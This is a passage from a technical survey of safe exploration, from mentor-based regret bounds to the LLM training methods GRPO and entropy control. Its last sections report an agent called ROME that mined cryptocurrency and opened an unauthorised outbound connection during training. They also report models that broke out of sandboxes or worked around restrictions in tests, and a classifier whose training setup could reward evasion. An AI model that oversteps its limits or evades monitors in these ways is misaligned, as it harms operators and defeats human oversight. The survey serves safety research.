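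Plaut and colleagues split this regret into the loss from choosing worse actions than the mentor would in the same states and the loss from ending up in worse states. The second part looks harder, but their algorithm never uses the payoffs, so its guarantee holds for many definitions of catastrophe at once. They can therefore define catastrophe to include drifting into states that the mentor would have avoided. The regret over T steps is at most T + 1 times the regret in the catastrophe model. Since the regret in the catastrophe model approaches zero, so does the average regret per step.

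The bounds on regret and on the number of questions now both grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Again ignoring constants, a million steps would require about 32,000 questions for n = 1 and 530,000 for n = 10. Kosoy earlier proved a regret guarantee with a mentor, but only for a finite number of states and hypotheses. However, Kosoy's agent can eventually become optimal even if its mentor is not, as long as the mentor acts safely and sometimes takes the best action. Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that the agent will do about as well as the mentor.

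### Learning without a mentor

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with the option of doing nothing. In each round the agent either abstains, which gives a reward of 0 and no information, or commits to an existing policy, whose reward is at most 1 but can be negative without limit. The policy is known to earn a positive reward at one familiar input, and its reward changes at a limited rate as inputs move away from that one.

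An algorithm that always commits in the first round can have infinite expected regret if very distant inputs are common enough. Standard algorithms often commit in the first round because they start by trying every action once. If every input is very far from the familiar one, no algorithm, however cautious, can guarantee that its average regret will approach zero.

Liaw and Plaut's algorithm commits only within a distance of ln T, about 14 units for a million rounds, and gives up on any region where the data show that committing does harm. For any fixed distribution of inputs, its average regret goes to zero. Inside the trusted region, however, the agent learns by taking real losses, which it can make up for if T is large enough. The model therefore does not cover a mistake like the diver's, which later success cannot offset.

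### What each approach assumes

The safe-set algorithms of the previous section avoid the impossibility results by assuming a safe seed and some form of smoothness. Other methods rely on different knowledge or help, and many combine several kinds. The table shows what each assumption would do for the diver.

| Assumption | Methods that use it | Effect on the fatal chest | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
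| Safe seed | SafeMDP, ActSafe | The diver starts safely but may never certify the chest | New tasks may have no known safe start |
| Smoothness | SafeOpt, CoLSafe-MDP, learning by asking | Helps only if nearby cells reveal something about the chest | Danger can begin abruptly |
| Accurate simulator | Domain randomisation | The diver can open the chest in simulation, but the designers must know what is in it | Unknown dangers are missing from the simulator |
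| Conservative policy | SOOPER, PI-SRL | The diver can stay away and forgo any treasure | The policy may be unsafe in new states |
| Mentor | Mentee, Golden Handcuffs, learning by asking | The diver gets the treasure if the mentor knows it is there | The mentor may be absent, slow or wrong |

### How realistic the assumptions are

Smoothness depends on how the designers describe the world. In an example from the 2025 work, spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres on an X-ray probably carry similar cancer risks. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 millimetres, a description that treated the two sizes as close would mislead the agent. The ledge has such a jump, since one centimetre can separate safe driving from a fall. Distance from the edge does change smoothly, so the designers can use it to measure safety, but only because they already know that the edge is the danger. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm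 doesn't need to be given L or the description, but it must measure perfectly how far each new state is from earlier ones, and they acknowledge that reliably detecting unfamiliar situations remains an open problem.

Assuming a conservative policy is reasonable for machines that already have a working controller. Some methods can then satisfy safety constraints that they don't know at the start. Plaut, Zhu and Russell point out that these methods need a policy that meets the constraints with some margin, an agent that observes its safety costs, and periodic resets. According to Liaw and Plaut, the resulting bounds usually get worse as the margin shrinks. Their own agent needs a safe way to abstain, which the ledge robot has because it can stop, but a helicopter in flight lacks.

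Mentors already exist in some settings, such as backup drivers in self-driving cars. A mentor also has an easier job than a supervisor who must block every dangerous action, because a mentor only has to know one safe action. But Liaw and Plaut doubt that every deployed system could have a human supervisor. The number of questions is also a problem. At ten steps a second, the ledge robot takes a million steps in about 28 hours, so even 32,000 questions, the figure for a single dimension, would mean one roughly every three seconds.

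A mentor with a good safety record may also fail when it takes over from other policies because, as Ebtekar and Cohen note, it inherits the situation they have created. For example, a pilot who has never crashed from level flight may be unable to save a helicopter that is already spinning.

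## Exploration in the training of language-model agents

Language models also learn by trial and error, but few of the assumptions used to keep robots safe hold for them. After a model has learned to predict text, its developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning on tasks such as solving mathematics problems, writing programs or operating a computer.

### Sampling one token at a time

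A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this process in the usual terms of reinforcement learning. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model itself. An episode is one complete answer. The reward usually comes only at the end, for instance 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

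At each step the model gives every token v in its vocabulary a score z_v. A program then draws the next token by Boltzmann selection, so the probability π(v | s) is proportional to exp(z_v / τ), where τ is the temperature.

Suppose a model has to solve x² − 5x + 6 = 0 and has written "We can". Only three tokens are plausible next:

| Next token | Score | Probability at τ = 0.6 | Probability at τ = 1.2 |
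|---|---|---|---|
| factor | 2 | 81.7% | 61.6% |
| complete (the square) | 1 | 15.4% | 26.8% |
| guess | 0 | 2.9% | 11.6% |

Doubling the temperature makes the model guess four times as often. Sampling with a temperature is dithering because the probabilities depend only on the scores, not on how much evidence supports them.

A common training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), draws several answers to the same question and compares them. If R_i is the reward for answer i, every token in that answer gets the *advantage*

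A_i = (R_i − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

If two answers out of eight are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The algorithm then makes the tokens of the correct answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

### How token sampling differs from noise in a robot

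A trained robot usually steers back after a random perturbation, but a language model can't take back a token, and every later token depends on it. For example, if a model solving a quadratic equation draws "factor", it will probably go on to write (x − 2)(x − 3), and if it draws "guess", it will try numbers. Although the program makes a new random draw for each token, one early draw can affect the whole answer, much as a perturbation held for an entire drive affects a robot's whole path.

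Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Let It Calm*, tested how much the timing matters. They let a model begin an answer, branched it into several continuations at different points, and took a majority vote among the final answers. On a multiple-choice test, branching early gave more accurate votes than branching late.

Tokens also have no natural order, so a model can't vary its choice slightly, as a driver can by steering two degrees further to the right. An unlikely token may be a synonym of the likely one or nonsense. Suppose that at each step, tokens that would ruin the answer have a total probability of 0.1 per cent. An answer of 1,000 tokens then avoids them all 37 per cent of the time. If a higher temperature raises that probability to 0.5 per cent, the figure falls to 0.7 per cent. This calculation exaggerates the damage, because models can sometimes notice and correct a slip, but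 it shows why developers can't simply turn up the temperature to get more exploration.

Token sampling works only because of pretraining. A model that chose uniformly from 100,000 tokens would write any particular ten-token sentence about once in 10^50 attempts. A pretrained model writes sensible sentences from the start, and some of them are correct solutions. In *Reasoning with Exploration*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model before any reinforcement learning. On the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), it was right in only 5.2 per cent of attempts, but in 256 attempts it solved two thirds of the problems at least once. On those problems, a policy gradient method has correct answers to reinforce. But if the model solves a problem only once in 10,000 attempts, a group of eight answers contains a correct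 one less than 0.1 per cent of the time.

### Entropy collapse

Reinforcement learning makes successful answers more likely, so the model tries alternatives less often and has fewer chances to find out that one of them is better. *Entropy collapse* is the premature narrowing of the model's choices during training. Researchers track it with the average entropy of the next token,

H = −Σ_v π(v | s) log π(v | s).

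In the equation example, H is 0.56 at τ = 0.6 and 0.90 at τ = 1.2. It is zero when the model gives one token a probability of 1.

In one of Cheng and colleagues' training runs, the average entropy fell to 0.03, which they treat as a collapse. That entropy is equivalent to a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 99.5 and 0.5 per cent. Their main run used a common precaution called *clip-higher*, and after 2,000 updates its entropy was still 0.34, equivalent to probabilities of about 89 and 11 per cent. PPO and GRPO normally stop rewarding increases in a token's probability once it has grown by 20 per cent in an update. A token at 50 per cent can therefore reach 60, while one at 1 per cent can reach only 1.2. Clip-higher raises this limit, which helps rare tokens most.

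Training can reduce variety even without a full collapse. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in a single attempt, followed by the percentage solved at least once in 256 attempts for AIME and in 16 for MATH500, an easier test.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 5.2 / 66.7 | 2.2 / 50.0 | 54.4 / 88.8 |
| After GRPO | 11.9 / 46.7 | 10.7 / 50.0 | 55.3 / 65.4 |
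| After GRPO with an entropy term | 12.6 / 56.7 | 11.8 / 53.3 | 58.5 / 74.0 |

GRPO more than doubled the single-attempt success rate on AIME 2024, but the trained model could no longer solve some problems that the original model had solved at least once.

### Changing the temperature or the advantage

*Let It Calm* proposes starting each answer at a high temperature and cooling it as the answer goes on. For token t, the temperature is

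τ_t = max(1 + τ_max − e^(t/d), τ_min).

With τ_max = 1.2, τ_min = 0.1 and d = 25, the temperature drops from 1.2 to 0.1 in about 19 tokens. Because answers get longer during training, d grows by 5 with each update, so after 100 updates the same drop takes about 390 tokens. The program leaves the temperature at 1 for the first few tokens, where models tend to write stock phrases.

The argument for cooling, or lowering the sampling temperature over the course of an answer, is that each word narrows what can sensibly follow. Yang, Yang and colleagues cite a theorem for this, but uncertainty can also rise from one token to the next, for example right after a stock phrase. Their measurements are better support, since average entropy fell over the course of an answer in one model. Three small models generally solved more problems at least once in 16 attempts when trained with cooling than when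 trained at a fixed temperature of 0.6, 1.0 or 1.2.

The entropy term in the table above comes from Cheng and colleagues, who leave the temperature alone and change the advantage:

new A = A + min(αH, |A| / κ), with α = 0.4 and κ = 2 for GRPO.

For a token that the model chose when H was 0.9, an advantage of 1.73 in a correct answer rises to 2.09. An advantage of −0.58 in a wrong answer shrinks to −0.29, which halves the token's penalty. The advantage barely changes for a token chosen when H was near zero.

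This improved every GRPO result in the table. On AIME 2024 and MATH500, however, the original model still solved more problems than either trained version when all were given many attempts. The AIME gains are also small in absolute terms, since ten percentage points is three problems. The method left the model less random than ordinary GRPO did, with an entropy of 0.17 after 2,000 updates, half that of ordinary GRPO. It rewards decisions made under uncertainty, and the model then becomes more confident about them. An ordinary entropy bonus raised entropy, but it made training unstable after about 1,500 updates.

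In *Look Inward to Explore Outward* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), the model learns its own temperature. Before each token, a small additional network takes the model's internal state as input and either keeps the current temperature or draws a new one between 0.6 and 1.5. The network is trained on the same reward as the model, so it can learn where variation increases the reward. The network learned to use higher temperatures on harder problems and at words such as "assume" and "consider", and lower ones during calculations.

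Zhou and colleagues compared this with other temperature rules on two models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved in single attempts over six mathematics tests, then the percentage solved at least once in eight attempts over three of those tests.

| Temperature during training | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.6 | 27.7 / 57.7 | 37.6 / 68.0 |
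| Fixed at 1.0 | 28.9 / 56.1 | 38.5 / 68.4 |
| Fixed at 1.2 | 29.4 / 59.6 | 39.6 / 68.2 |
| Cooled from 1.2 to 0.1 | 29.4 / 59.7 | 39.7 / 68.8 |
| Learned, one value per answer | 28.3 / 59.4 | 38.8 / 69.2 |
| Learned, adjustable at each token | 30.5 / 61.8 | 40.9 / 73.5 |

Cooling did barely better than a fixed temperature of 1.2. The comparison may understate the benefit of cooling, because Yang, Yang and colleagues found that their largest model needed a minimum temperature of 0.8, not 0.1. The learned temperature beat the best fixed one by about one percentage point on single attempts and by more on repeated attempts, but it slowed training of the smaller model by about 13 per cent. A version that drew a new temperature at every token did worse, which suggests that changing the noise too often adds randomness without helping the model learn.

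### Is any of this deep exploration?

None of these methods explores deeply, because none chooses tokens for what they would let the model learn later. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens, not how uncertain it is about their consequences. A model may give "so" and "thus" similar probabilities even though it would learn nothing from trying both. The learned temperature comes closer to directing exploration, since it responds to what has worked before, but it does not track which approaches the model has yet to try.

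Yang, Jiang and colleagues similarly write that temperature sampling "does not systematically encourage structural or deep exploration". They find that most methods still work at the level of tokens, so a model can produce many differently worded answers that all follow the same plan. Some methods give bonuses for whole answers that differ from earlier ones, though nobody had compared them on a shared benchmark. Others, such as R³, change the starting point. R³ starts the model near the end of a worked solution and gradually moves the start backwards, just as a diver could learn to reach the chest by starting one cell above it.

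The closest approach from 2026 is *POETS*, which trains an ensemble of policies on differently resampled data and treats their disagreement as epistemic uncertainty. Training several complete language models would take too much compute, so the method uses a lighter form of ensemble. *POETS* claims that this approximates Thompson sampling, which is a more modest claim than deep exploration. If each answer counts as a single choice, as in a bandit problem, there are no later steps to plan for. For an agent that issues hundreds of commands, the ensemble would also have to carry uncertainty about distant results back to the early commands, as RLSVI does.

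### Commands on real computers: the ROME case

Developers train language models on mathematics problems, where a wrong answer does no harm, but they also train agents that run programs, edit files and use networks. A token that such an agent samples can be part of a command that a real computer carries out.

ROME is an agent of this kind, built on an open language model by a team affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. The team's paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), reports that early one morning during training, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a badly configured network or an outside attacker. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs. When the developers compared the times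 of the alerts with their training logs, they found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code.

The agent had used the team's processors to mine cryptocurrency. It had also opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer. This type of connection can let someone bypass a firewall's checks on incoming traffic. No prompt had asked for the mining or the connection, and the tasks required neither. Axios publicised the case in March 2026 with *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto*. The headline overstates the evidence, since the paper describes misused processors and unauthorised connections, not an agent that moved itself elsewhere.

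The developers think the behaviour arose from "instrumental side effects" of using reinforcement learning to train the agent to complete tasks with tools autonomously. They did not test this explanation against others, and the case doesn't show that random sampling was the cause.

Sampling could have contributed to the violations. If a harmful command has a one in a million chance of appearing in an episode, there is a 63 per cent chance that it will appear at least once in a million episodes. But pretraining may have already made such commands fairly likely, or faulty rewards may have reinforced them. Researchers could test these explanations by rerunning the same tasks at several temperatures, with copies of the model from before and after reinforcement learning. If the violations disappeared at low temperatures, sampling would be the likely cause. If they appeared only after training,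 regardless of temperature, faulty rewards would be the more likely explanation.

An experiment at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, shows that rewards can have this effect. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that it could win by cheating. In simulated tests, the trained model broke out of its restricted environment and attacked other systems. Before this training, the model did not behave as badly. Anthropic doesn't regard cheating in training as the only cause of such behaviour, and the experiment used a different model from ROME.

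### Why sandboxing is the main safeguard

A *sandbox* is an isolated computing environment that limits what a program can reach. In the system used to train ROME, each task runs in its own sandbox, so an agent that crashes or deletes its files does not affect other tasks. Each sandbox also has rules that restrict its network access.

Developers rely on sandboxes because a sandbox restricts the consequences of commands, so developers don't have to predict which ones are dangerous. Nobody can list every harmful command, and the same command may be harmless on one machine and disastrous on another. The agent can still try anything in a sandbox, which lets developers keep ordinary temperature sampling.

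A barrier makes exploration safe only if it is complete, though. ROME opened a connection to the outside, so its barrier was not as complete as the developers had assumed. Anthropic had similar trouble in tests of Claude's hacking skills. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but an outside partner had misconfigured the environment, and the models gained access to real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four such incidents. An automated search of about 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement learning, found no others as serious.

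Those incidents happened in testing, not training, as did those that led Anthropic to restrict its evaluations further. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website or worked around a restriction to reach data. The company judged the impact minimal. In October 2026 it suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The cases are not evidence about exploration, but the remedy would be the same in training, where developers would also remove the connection instead of trusting the model not to misuse it.

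A sandbox can also have a safety filter inside it. After the hacking incidents, Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and added a classifier to them. A similar classifier in its evaluations looks for attempts to escape, blocks the command before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. In training, if the model gets no reward when the classifier catches it but can complete the task when the classifier fails to, a policy gradient will favour behaviour the classifier misses. Anthropic therefore modified the training version to avoid rewarding evasion.

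The two-way table of exploration methods and protections has no column for sandboxes, because a sandbox changes neither the agent's objective nor the actions it tries. Temperature sampling in a sandbox therefore counts as dithering with no protection, and adding a classifier moves it to the safety-filter column. The safe-set column stays empty, as do all the cells that combine deep exploration with protection. A constraint on cost would fill another cell, but someone first has to define the cost.

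### What a cost or a safe set would require

A cost function needs events that a computer can detect and assign to a particular episode, such as blocked connections, changes to files outside the task's folder and unexplained use of processors. ROME's developers had to match alerts with logs by hand, but a training system could record such events automatically. The developers sort the risks into three groups: harmful actions, breaches of the limits that people have set, and behaviour that people can't trust or check. Breaches of explicit limits are the easiest to count. Deception, in the third group, is much harder because the agent conceals the events that the cost function needs to detect.

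Rare violations are also hard to learn from. If one episode in 100,000 contains a violation and each update uses 1,000 episodes, about 99 per cent of updates will contain no violations. A Lagrangian method would then lower its penalty for violations towards zero, and the model would learn almost nothing about avoiding them. Developers can create more examples by building tasks that tempt the agent to break a rule, as ROME's developers did after the incidents, but the agent then learns only about dangers the developers have thought of.

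A safe set is even harder to build, because the methods that expand one assume that similar actions have similar consequences. One wrong character in a command can delete all of a user's files instead of a temporary folder. Developers would have to compare commands by their effects, such as which files they change, which machines they contact and how much money they spend. They would also need a model that predicts those effects and has high uncertainty where its predictions are likely to be wrong.

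The safe seed could be a short list of commands that only read files inside the sandbox. To expand it, the agent would need to be able to recover from its mistakes, as Moldovan and Abbeel required of robots. Restoring a saved copy of the sandbox can bring back a deleted file or fix a broken program, but it can't recall a message that has already reached someone outside.
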